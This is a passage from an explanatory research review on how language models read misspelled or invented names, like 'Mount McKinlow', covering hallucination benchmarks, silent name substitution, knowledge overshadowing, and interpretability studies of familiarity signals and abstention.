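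Even names with different tokens can end up with similar hidden states. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They then added a stray letter or digit to an important word in each definition, changing "young" to "youneg", for example, which a tokeniser may split into "you" and "neg". On definitions that the models had solved without the error, Gemma 2 2B still gave the right word 86% of the time, and the 27B version 95%.

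Tsuji and colleagues also switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to errors. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 86% to 73% on the misspelled definitions and from 100% to 84% on the clean ones, so these neurons seem to help with reading in general rather than act as a separate spelling corrector. If a model reads "McKinlow" as "McKinley" in this way, the correction may be part of ordinary reading, which could be one reason the reply doesn't mention it.

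The affine map from the section on recall shows what similar hidden states would do to the answer. If o = W s + b for both names, the constant b cancels when we subtract one output from the other:

o(McKinlow) − o(McKinley) = W [s(McKinlow) − s(McKinley)]

When the hidden states for McKinlow and McKinley are close, the outputs are close too, unless W magnifies the difference between them. Models do learn to separate some similar names, such as Austria and Australia, because their training text contains different facts about each. But a model would have had no text about McKinlow from which to learn to separate it from McKinley. This explanation is an inference, and heights may not follow an affine map closely.

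Real names make it easier to measure how much a model can still recall when a name is misspelled. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from a variant of a name to the right article. They asked 13 models the same question under the standard name and a variant, and checked whether the two answers were both right or both wrong. The models were most consistent for small changes of spelling, such as a missing accent or full stop, less consistent for common mistakes, such as "Christian Ronaldo", and least consistent for alternative names and abbreviations.

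Nishida and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy under one form of a name often depended both on how common that form is and on how frequently the entity appears under all its names. What a model learns under one spelling therefore seems to be partly available under others.

Changing a single letter in a name can be enough to stop a model from recalling a fact. Pythia-12B correctly answered that Stan Coveleski was a baseball player, but when the question spelled his surname "Covaleski", it answered "actor", which looks like a default occupation for a famous person. A model could likewise give McKinlow a typical height for a mountain, even though the name resembles McKinley.

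### Does resemblance make a model more likely to answer?

Jung and Gonen's invented names allow a rough test, because each one came from real names. Jung and Gonen calculated a hallucination rate for each name from 28 replies, four from each of seven open-weight models. They then measured how this rate correlated with several features of the names:

| Feature of the invented name | Correlation with hallucination rate | Models with the same sign |
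|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the real name it came from | 0.21 | 7 of 7 |
| Probability of the name as text | 0.19 | 7 of 7 |
| Greatest surprise at a boundary between words | −0.20 | 7 of 7 |
| Similarity between its words (fastText) | 0.11 | 6 of 7 |
| Similarity between its words (e5) | −0.03 | 4 of 7 |

A language model gives the probability of the name as text. Surprise is −log p, where p is the probability of what comes next, so a name has high surprise if one of its words is unexpected after the words before it. FastText and e5 measure how close words are in meaning.

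Models hallucinate more about names that look natural or stay close to a real one. The first three features all fit this pattern, but the correlations are weak. Squaring these rank correlations shows that each feature accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranking. We can't add the three figures together because the features overlap, since a name that stays close to a real one usually looks natural too.

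The true effect of resemblance could be larger than 0.21. A rate based on 28 replies is imprecise, and random error tends to weaken correlations. Every name in PhantomBench also contains parts of real ones, so the test includes no names that are completely unlike real ones. A close resemblance can also lead a model to ask whether the user made a typo, which Jung and Gonen count as abstention. If some close lookalikes lead to more invented answers and others to more corrections, the two effects would partly cancel out.

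However, the subject may be the cause instead of the resemblance. Some kinds of invented name could both resemble real names more closely and concern subjects that models are more likely to answer questions about. To find out, researchers would have to vary the resemblance while keeping the subject the same.

Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, built names for this kind of comparison. A bacterium has a two-part name: *Escherichia coli* belongs to the genus *Escherichia*, and "coli" identifies the species. They made four sets of 50 invented names:

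- two English words, such as "Blue Apple";
- two Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum";
- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus";
- an invented genus with a real species word, such as "Pseudobacterium coli".

They asked 57 models how much they knew about each bacterium. The models had to choose "limited", "intermediate" or "extensive", and two of the three versions of the question also allowed "NA" for no knowledge. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of replies, and the worst in about 65%. Counting "limited" as a partial hallucination widens the range to 0.5–92%.

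These totals combine all four sets, so they show how much models differ but not how much a real genus matters. "Limited" is also hard to interpret for *Escherichia phantasmus*, because Münch and colleagues define it as knowing "only basic facts or context", and a model that knows the genus knows some context.

A test with people's names found no sign that sharing part of a famous name makes models claim more knowledge. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, took 995 public figures and gave each one several control names. Some controls shared the figure's first name, some shared the surname and some were unrelated. The researchers then asked three models whether they recognised a specific person by each name:

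| Model | Same first name | Same surname | Unrelated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.0% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.5% | 11.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

All three models claimed to recognise the unrelated names slightly more often than the others. But many people share a surname, so "Swift" alone is weak evidence of which Swift someone means. "McKinlow" is a different kind of lookalike because it resembles the whole of a distinctive name.

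### Guessing from how a name sounds

A name can also influence the answer without resembling any particular entity. *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) raised this as an objection to earlier research that treated BERT's correct answers as evidence of stored facts. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis and Kurdish for Kad Merad, who are also French actors. Jean is a typical French name and Ceccaldi sounds Italian, so BERT could have reached both answers from the names alone.

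Poerner and colleagues removed the questions that were easiest to guess. One filter deleted questions whose subject contained the answer, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. For another, they asked BERT, for example, in which language "Jean" and "Marais" were common names, and deleted the question about Jean Marais's native language if the right answer was among BERT's top three for either name. BERT's accuracy fell by about 5 to 10 percentage points, which suggests that it had guessed some of its correct answers.

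More recent work treats such guesses as a useful ability. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested models on voters in Florida and North Carolina who had reported their own race. The best accuracy from names was 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for a standard method that combines surnames with neighbourhoods.

In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, Inoshita (2026) deliberately used facts about people with similar names to predict a person's nationality. Inoshita had a model recall famous people with the same or a very similar name, then took a vote among their nationalities. The method chose the right one of 99 nationalities 81.7% of the time and did better than asking the model directly.

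Borrowing from a similar real name can produce good guesses about a person's nationality or language, because people with similar names often come from the same country. It can also produce worthless guesses about height or date of birth. For example, there is no particular reason for mountains with similar names to be similar in height.

The sound of an invented name could also suggest a different answer from the real name it resembles. "Mc" is common in Scottish and Irish names, so a model might place Mount McKinlow in Scotland, where the highest mountain, Ben Nevis, is only about 4,400 feet tall. That would lower the model's height estimate, while the resemblance to McKinley would raise it.

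### Does the answer move towards the real entity?

The pull toward a real name is clearest when a model substitutes it for the invented one without saying so. Jung and Gonen give the example of a model that replaced the invented term "deathinducing excitation" with the real "death-inducing signaling complex".

Jung and Gonen looked for replaced names in the replies that their automatic judge had marked as hallucinations. In 3,656 of these replies, the invented name didn't appear in its original form. Their software identified the name used instead and divided the number of single-character edits between the two names by their length. "Mount McKinlow" and "Mount McKinley" differ by two edits in 14 characters, so they are about 0.14 apart.

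In 1,828 replies, the distance was 0.2 or less. Only 327 of these replies used a new name that appears in the document collection Dolma, so in most cases the model had changed one unattested name into another. Jung and Gonen inspected 97 of the 327, covering 50 invented names. For 25 of those names, the new form meant the same thing, as when "constantflow element" became "constant flow element". For 20 it meant something different, and the other five were unclear.

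Treating all 327 replies as abstentions would lower the average hallucination rate by only 0.45 percentage points, so near-identical substitutions have little effect on PhantomBench's results. This doesn't measure how common silent substitution is overall, because at distances above 0.2 the software often picked out the wrong words or found replies in which the model openly told the user about the change. PhantomBench's names also tend to combine parts of several real ones, whereas McKinlow has one obvious counterpart.

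The real name influenced the replies about the "Delta Air train crash" more loosely. The replies from Gemma, Mistral and Qwen all mention Delta Air Lines, the real company whose name partly appears in the invented one, but no single real accident appears in all of them. The models seem to have made up new events from things connected with Delta and with trains.

Wang and Song's study comes closest to a controlled test of near-identical names. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, such as someone who had recently joined a community choir, and asked the models for the person's occupation, age group and country. The texts contained none of this information, so the correct choice was "cannot determine". They used famous names, control names, and versions of each famous name with a single edit, such as one changed letter.

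When a text used the exact name of a public figure, GPT-5.6 Luna gave that figure's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than for an unrelated name. When the name was one edit away from the real one, it used the public figure's details only about 1% of the time. Sharing only a first name or surname had no effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't use the public figure's occupation, age or country for any of the names, including the exact ones.

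The models could usually detect the resemblance. When Wang and Song gave them a name by itself, with a field for noting a similar one, Claude linked the altered names to the right public figure 66.0% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 79.2% and Gemini 95.3%. A model can therefore connect a misspelled name with a famous person without using that person's details.

The name could have a stronger effect on a question about McKinlow's height than in Wang and Song's tests, where the models were told to use only the text and had an easy way to abstain. When Wang and Song offered a bonus for specific answers, the effect of an exact famous name on GPT-5.6 Luna's occupation labels rose from 17.0 to 29.3 points. A user who asks for a height also wants the model to use what it remembers.

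*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model might ignore the letters that set two names apart. It examines pairs of statements that share most of their text but have different answers. If one statement is much more common in training, its answer can displace the other. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un", apparently giving little weight to the word "singer".

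They measured the effect with a ratio:

R = P(common answer | rare prompt) / P(common answer | common prompt)

For our two mountains, R would be the probability that the model answers 20,310 when asked about McKinlow, divided by the probability that it gives the same answer for McKinley. R would be 0 if the model never gave that height for McKinlow and 1 if it were equally likely to give it for both names.

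Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, so that they could control how often each statement appeared. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of three quantities: how much more common one statement was, how long the whole prompt was compared with the part that differed, and how large the model was. For popularity, the formula is:

R = α log(P / P₀)

P is the ratio of examples of the common statement to examples of the rare one, and α and P₀ are constants. Zhang and colleagues tested values of P from 2 to 100.

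McKinley is far better known than McKinlow, and the two names differ only in a short ending, so both conditions favour a high R. But the formula can't predict its value. The training text has no examples of McKinlow, so the formula would require dividing by zero. Also, every rare statement in the experiments had a correct answer that the common one could displace. McKinlow has no correct height, so the competition would come from the heights of mountains in general.

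Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, while Tsuji and colleagues found that larger models handled typing errors better. Both results may come from the same tendency to read unusual text as the familiar text it resembles. If so, a larger model might correctly interpret more misspelled questions about McKinley but also give McKinley's height for more mountains that don't exist.

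### How a minority of the probability can produce the likeliest answer

Suppose a model gives McKinlow a height, and its distribution is a mixture with a weight of 0.3 on McKinley's height and 0.7 on mountains in general:

P(height) = 0.3 × P(height | McKinley) + 0.7 × P(height | mountains in general)

Suppose, for simplicity, that the McKinley part always gives 20,310 feet and the general part is spread evenly over the 14,000 whole numbers from 5,000 to 18,999. Then 20,310 has a probability of 0.3, and each of the other heights has a probability of 0.7 / 14,000 = 0.00005. The lookalike's height is 6,000 times as likely as any other single answer, even though the other answers together have a 70% probability. In 100 sampled replies, we would expect about 30 to give 20,310 and about 70 to give other heights, nearly all different.

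These weights are invented, but 20,310 would still be the most common answer if McKinley's weight were much smaller. Suppose the most popular height in the general part has a 2% share of it. Then 20,310 is the most common answer whenever McKinley's weight w satisfies w > 0.02 × (1 − w), or w > 0.0196 approximately. So McKinley's weight may be very small even if 20,310 is the most common single answer.

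Whether greedy decoding chooses McKinley's height, 20,310, depends on the tokeniser, even when the probability of each height is the same. If a token can hold up to three digits, the first token is "20" with probability 0.30, while each of the 14 other possibilities, from "5" to "18", has probability 0.05. The model writes "20" and then completes McKinley's height. If each digit is a separate token, the model writes "1" first, because the heights from 10,000 to 18,999 all begin with "1" and together have a probability of 0.45. It then gives an ordinary mountain's height.

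The model might also blend the two influences before it chooses a number. Its hidden state could lie between those for McKinley and a typical mountain along a direction that represents elevation. With these weights, the average height is about 14,500 feet, so such a model might give heights near that figure and almost never write McKinley's 20,310. A researcher who counted only exact matches would miss McKinley's influence.

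### When the name is probably a typing error

Someone who types "Mount McKinlow" may well mean Mount McKinley, and a model that did not allow for this would be less useful. Wikipedia maintains redirects for common mistakes for the same reason. Users also want a model to work out what "youneg" means.

Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who ask for the height of Mount McKinlow mean McKinley. A bare reply of "20,310 feet" gives those 99 the right height but doesn't tell them they have the name wrong, and it leaves the other person with a false belief about a different mountain. Guessing McKinley is sensible, but the reply is at fault for not mentioning the substitution. A reply such as "I don't know of a Mount McKinlow, but Mount McKinley is 20,310 feet tall" avoids both problems with a few extra words.

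An open correction is also easier to check. If the user did mean another mountain, perhaps a local hill or a place in a novel, they can see at once that the model has misunderstood them. When two medicines have similar names, stating the correction could prevent a dangerous mistake.

### A test with lookalike mountains

No one seems to have run a controlled test that asks models for the heights of invented mountains with lookalike names. Such a test could start with about 200 real mountains of very different heights, for which the model gives the correct height each time. For each mountain, the researchers would invent a close lookalike name, such as "McKinlow", and a control name that resembles no known mountain's name. They would match the two names for length, apparent language and probability as text, so that the lookalikes didn't sound more natural than the controls. They would also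 search for each name to check that no real mountain has it.

The model would then answer the same question about every name many times, with the same freedom to abstain. The difference in answer rates would show whether resemblance makes the model more willing to answer:

effect on willingness = answer rate for lookalikes − answer rate for controls

Replies that explicitly suggest the user meant the real mountain would need their own category. Otherwise, a model that got better at noticing typing errors would seem to have become less willing to answer for some other reason.

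To measure the pull, the researchers would compare each height the model gives with the height of the real mountain behind the lookalike:

ln(height given) = a + β ln(height of the real mountain)

A β of 0 would mean that the real mountain's height has no influence on the answers, and a β of 1 would mean that they rise and fall in full proportion to it. The researchers would fit the same equation to the control names, using the height of the mountain each name was paired with, and would expect a β near 0. Counting exact matches would also help to distinguish a mixture from a blend, because a mixture should produce far more exact copies of the real heights than a blend.

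The model may give heights for only some of the names, which can bias the results. If it answers mostly when it mistakes a lookalike for a real mountain, the pull toward real heights will look stronger than it would across all the names. A second round with the instruction "Answer with a number only" would reduce this bias by getting a height for nearly every name, but it would show little about how willing the model is to answer.

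## How does a model tell a familiar name from an unfamiliar one?

If resemblance to McKinley makes a model more likely to give McKinlow a height, the model's hidden states probably represent the name as familiar. Researchers have found signals in hidden states that separate names a model has learned about from names it hasn't. They have also altered those signals to see whether the model then answers or abstains.

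One way to find such a signal is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. A common kind calculates:

P(familiar) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · s + b))

Here s is the hidden state, and the researcher fits w and b so that familiar names get high probabilities and unfamiliar names get low ones. Emneby and colleagues found with birth years that even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

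Sparse autoencoders find signals without any labelled names. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum:

s ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, which researchers call a latent, and the number a in front of it measures how active that latent is. Training penalises the network both for errors in the sum and for using many latents at once, so most of the a values are zero for any one token. Researchers then look at the text that activates a latent to work out what it responds to.

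They test whether a latent affects behaviour by steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the hidden state while the model is running. Heinzerling and Inui did the same with directions for numbers.

### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for latents that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had two Gemma 2 base models complete facts about them, such as who directed a film. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the rest.

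These labels describe what the model has learned, so many real things are labeled "unknown". The labels can also be wrong, because a model can correctly guess a fact about a film that was not in its training data, or it may have learned about a film but none of the facts in the test.

For each latent, Ferrando and colleagues looked at the last token of every name and calculated:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

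To find latents that respond to unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They wanted latents that work for any subject, so they ranked each one by its lowest separation across the four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, the best latents in each layer separated known from unknown names increasingly well until about layer 9 of 26, after which the separation levelled off.

The top known-entity latent was active on LeBron James, San Francisco, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The top unknown-entity latent was active on a made-up player called Wilson Brown, a city called Anthon, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latents were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity latents less often.

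The researchers then steered the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions. When they added the unknown-entity direction, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction made it decline slightly less often. For example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown without steering, but made up an answer when the known-entity direction was added.

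Ferrando and colleagues also edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the model then abstained much less often. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

The sparse autoencoders learned these latents from the base model, which nobody had trained to decline to answer. So the base model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and later training seems to have connected that distinction to declining.

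The unknown-entity latent may also interfere with recall. The attention heads that carry an attribute from the name to the end of the question attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention to the name, even when the model knew the entity. A model that treats McKinlow as unfamiliar might therefore draw less on the name and more on the word "height", though the researchers did not test this.

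Gemma 2 2B's answers were still unreliable when it was asked directly whether it knew an entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities in response to questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", and steering changed its answers only slightly.

### Abstention as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, seems to decline to answer by default, and that a familiar name suppresses this default. The researchers traced how features inside the model, which are similar to the latents above, raise or lower one another's activity.

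"Can't answer" features were active by default for almost any question in the chat format. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them, while features for known entities and known answers weakened them. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays because the features connected with Jordan activated the known-entity features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features.

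The name "Michael Batkin" was unfamiliar to the model, so nothing suppressed its default response of declining to answer. It responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model named a sport for Batkin, such as chess.

The default depended on the chat format. When the researchers gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". This may partly explain why a model is more likely to give a height after "The height of Mount McKinlow, in feet, is" than after a chat question.

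If abstention is the default, the model can decline a question about a new name simply because the name is unfamiliar, even if nothing about it looks suspicious. But the model can fail to abstain when it recognises a name and lacks the requested fact. Anthropic found that the known-entity features can become active when the model knows little about a person beyond the name, and that they then suppress abstention by mistake.

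When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that other people wrote. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any suppression, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

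Karpathy works on the kind of neural network the paper describes, so the model made a reasonable guess about a person in that field. The equivalent guess for McKinlow would be an ordinary mountain height.

These results come from a handful of prompts and one model, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Some edits also failed. Activating the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the successful edits had to be much larger than the features' ordinary activity. Other models may have a weaker default tendency to decline, or none. Gemma 3 12B is unlikely to have a strong one, because it answered most of PhantomBench's questions about the meanings of invented names.

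### Does the model use these latents when nobody is steering it?

Strong steering can push a latent far beyond any value it reaches on ordinary text, and the model's behavior may then have little to do with how it normally decides. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* with the best known-entity and unknown-entity latents from Gemma 2 2B.

They first confirmed the earlier findings. They measured how well each latent separates known from unknown names using the AUROC, the chance that a random name from one group scores higher than a random name from the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The known-entity latent scored 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent 0.745.

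On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity latent raised the abstention rate from 33% to 79%. Ferrando and colleagues had counted abstentions by searching replies for set phrases. Counted that way, the rate with steering would have been 92%, so the scoring method explains part of the gap between this result and the near-total abstention they found.

Che and Li then set the latent to chosen values at the last token of the name. On 400 new questions, its highest natural value was 31.7, while the published steering pushes it to about 117.8. They compared three conditions:

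| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 37.0% |
| 15.5 (near the top of its natural range) | 38.5% |
| 117.8 (the value that steering reaches) | 49.0% |

The rise of 1.5 percentage points at a natural value could easily be chance. Even the extreme value added only 12 points, compared with 46 for the published steering method. That method also edits every token from the name to the end of the prompt, which probably accounts for much of its extra effect.

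A test with nicknames gave a similar result for the known-entity latent. Over 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name into the question with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the latent's value lowered it by 0.2 points. So the hidden state at the end of the name carried the advantage through something other than this latent.

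Che and Li's main tests match a question about a known entity with a similar question about an unknown one and exchange values between them:

- Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown entity's question into the known entity's question. If the feature is enough to cause abstention, the model should now abstain more on the known entity.
- Removal copies the value the other way. If the model depends on the feature, it should now abstain less on the unknown entity.
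- Rescue starts with an edit at an earlier layer that makes the model abstain less on unknown entities. The researchers then restore the feature's original value at a later layer. If the earlier edit worked through this feature, much of the lost abstention should return.

The score for installation or removal is its effect divided by the natural difference in abstention, so a score of 1 means the feature accounts for the whole difference. For rescue, the score is the share of the earlier edit's effect that the restoration reverses.

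Across 148 matched pairs of known and unknown entities, Gemma abstained on 45 of the known ones and 86 of the unknown ones, a difference of 41. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value increased abstentions by a net 5, or 12% of that difference. Removing it reduced them by a net 3, or 7%. For the known-entity latent, the corresponding changes were 2 and 8.

To find out whether the problem lay with these single latents or with familiarity in general, Che and Li also tested a direction that uses the whole hidden state. They computed it by subtracting the average hidden state for known entities from the average for unknown ones. As an example of features that a model clearly uses, they took 147 that help a tiny model choose between verbs such as "is" and "are".

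| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Verb features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The four scores for the two latents are low, and none is clearly different from zero. But with only 148 pairs, the margins of error allow for true scores of about 0.24 to 0.39. The latents could still contribute modestly, and the missing rescue test might have shown that they do.

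The whole directions worked better, but in opposite ways in Llama and Gemma. In Llama, copying the direction's value from an unknown entity into a question about a known one was nearly enough to make the model treat the known entity as unknown, but copying a known entity's value into a question about an unknown one barely reduced abstention. This could happen if Llama carries the same information in several places, so that changing one of them can trigger abstention but cannot prevent it. In Gemma, copying the known entity's value had a large effect and copying the unknown entity's value had a small one, as we would expect if abstention needs this direction together with something else.

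Familiarity therefore seems to influence whether these models abstain, but one or two latents don't control abstention like a switch. The published latents are better thought of as markers of familiarity that can also change behaviour when someone alters their activations enough.

Two other studies from 2026 found similar gaps between detecting an unfamiliar name and controlling the reply. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found a direction in the hidden states that, from layer 5 onwards, perfectly separated fake entities from real ones. Steering along this direction made fabrication worse. The study attributes this to a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the reply and overwhelmed the signal of uncertainty.

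A different direction did make the model refuse, but it was poor at detecting fake entities. It was nearly perpendicular to the detection direction, with a cosine of only 0.12 to 0.20 between the two in four models. In a separate test, turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60%. The two directions were already separate before instruction tuning.

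Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* repeated the search for latents in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model that reasons before answering. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.814 and a probe had 0.887, a difference that could be due to chance. As in Gemma, the signal was strongest in the middle layers. Che and Li report that in Vicentino's study, steering with a single latent did not improve the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy, and switching off several latents increased hallucination.

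### Familiar names and real names

All of these tests compare things that are familiar to a model with things that aren't. To separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of existence, researchers need a third group of names that are real but obscure.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, built such a test for Bielik, a family of Polish language models. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), the test used 42 famous names, 42 obscure real names and 42 invented names. The invented names were plausible Polish ones like "Roman Lewandowicz", which recalls the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Brzezinka asked the models who or what each name was, and read their hidden states at the last token of the question, before they had written anything.

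Probes separated the famous names from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in all four models, including the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters. The invented names sometimes had slightly more tokens, but for athletes the number of tokens alone gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.68.

Brzezinka also tried a measure that needs no training. It calculates how widely activity is spread over the neurons in a layer:

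IPR = Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

Here aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, so pᵢ is its share of the total. The IPR is 1 if one neuron has all the activity and 0.01 if 100 neurons share all of it equally. Activity tended to be more spread out for unfamiliar names. Either the IPR or a related measure based on entropy, whichever did better, separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00.

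The obscure real names show what these measures respond to. For athletes, the AUROCs were:

| Comparison | Spread of activity | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and obscure real | 0.97–1.00 | 0.998–1.000 |
| Obscure real and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

The models separated famous athletes from obscure ones as cleanly as from invented ones. The difference between obscure and invented athletes was much smaller, so the main signal reflects familiarity rather than existence. Some difference remained, particularly for the probe, perhaps because the models had seen a few of the obscure athletes' names in training or because the invented names had slightly unusual spellings.

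A model presumably also registers some fictional names as familiar, such as Mount Doom, the volcano in *The Lord of the Rings*, because so many texts mention them. A signal that depends on how often a name appears in training text doesn't indicate whether the text was about something real.

A familiar name doesn't guarantee correct facts either. When Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete, a strict automatic judge accepted all five for 19 of the 42 athletes with the 11B model and for none with the 1.5B model. Small models often identified the person correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world title for Lewandowski. The strict judge also failed some answers only because they were cut short, but a more lenient one passed only 6 of the 42 athletes for the smallest model. Factual accuracy improved greatly with model size, even though the familiarity signal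 was nearly perfect in all the models.

### Familiarity comes in degrees

The famous and obscure groups in that study were far apart in fame. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) covered the range between them with 1,200 real Polish entities, sorted into ten levels by Wikipedia page views, and added 240 invented ones. It tested 12 models from the Polish families Bielik and PLLuM and from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.

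In the Polish models, the probe's score rose with popularity, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlations were at most 0.11. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3's correlation was about as low with 14 billion parameters as with 1.7 billion.

Two of the PLLuM models, the 12B and the 8B, are existing models that their developers trained further on Polish text. After this training, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 for the 12B model and from 0.19 to 0.36 for the 8B model. These increases support the idea that the signal reflects how much a model has read about something.

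The question's wording had less influence. In six Bielik and Gemma 4 models, Brzezinka replaced the Polish question with an English one but kept the names. A probe trained on one language retained 96–101% of its AUROC in the other. However, this test used the same names as the probe's training data, and in Gemma 4 the probe transferred less well to new names.

The probes also distinguished real names in a test set, including obscure ones, from invented names, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 for the largest model in each family. This may reflect familiarity rather than existence, because every real entity had a Polish Wikipedia page, so even the least popular had probably appeared in some models' training data.

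Spelling may also explain some of the result. A classifier that used only short sequences of letters from the names, without a language model, reached 0.786. The probes did better, but they may have partly detected how natural a name looks.

### From familiarity to abstention

A clear signal of unfamiliarity doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain. In Brzezinka's first study, the four Bielik models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented ones. They refused twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have made refusals and hedges less likely, but Gemma 4 12B often refused under the same instruction.

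Gemma refused to answer in all five samples for 7 of the famous athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 24 of the invented ones. It refused at least as often for real but obscure athletes as for invented ones, which fits a signal of familiarity.

Refusal rates also varied by subject. In Brzezinka's second study, Gemma 4 12B refused 52–64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of questions about real cities. Developers have good reasons to make a model cautious about people, since invented claims about someone can do harm. Such a model might readily give a height for an unfamiliar mountain even if it would decline to describe an unfamiliar person. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never refused in 1,600 answers each.

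Brzezinka also steered Gemma 4 12B by shifting its hidden states along the difference between the average hidden state for famous athletes and the average for obscure and invented ones. Shifting them towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting them towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Shifts of the same size in random directions never caused a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense.

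These edits were much smaller than the ones in Gemma 2. By Brzezinka's formula, the push that eliminated refusals was about 13% as long as the hidden state, and the push that produced 100% refusals was about 39% as long. Ferrando and colleagues' steering was about twice the length of the hidden state. Smaller edits are less likely to produce wholly unnatural hidden states, but Brzezinka applied them at every position, including while the model was writing its reply. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Gemma's refusals ordinarily depend on this direction. Exchanging natural values, as Che and Li did, would be a stricter test.

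### Would "Mount McKinlow" register as familiar?

Some examples suggest that a lookalike name would not register as familiar. Ferrando and colleagues list "Michael Joordan", which differs from the basketball player's name by one letter, among the names that activated the unknown-entity latent, along with "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men". But they chose these examples to illustrate what the latent responds to, so the examples don't show how often lookalikes activate it. "Michael Joordan" is also so close to the original that a model could treat it as unfamiliar at one layer and still connect it to the basketball player at another.

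There are also reasons to expect the opposite, because familiarity comes in degrees and the letters of a name partly predict whether it is real. "Mount McKinlow" looks like the name of a mountain, and it may share most of its tokens with the name of one of the best-known mountains in North America. A model would plausibly register it as more familiar than an invented name with no such counterpart, but this is still only a hypothesis.

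If resembling a real name made McKinlow register as familiar, the result could depend on what other information its hidden state carries. It might also contain the real mountain's height, much as copying the whole hidden state in the nickname test also transferred the correct facts.

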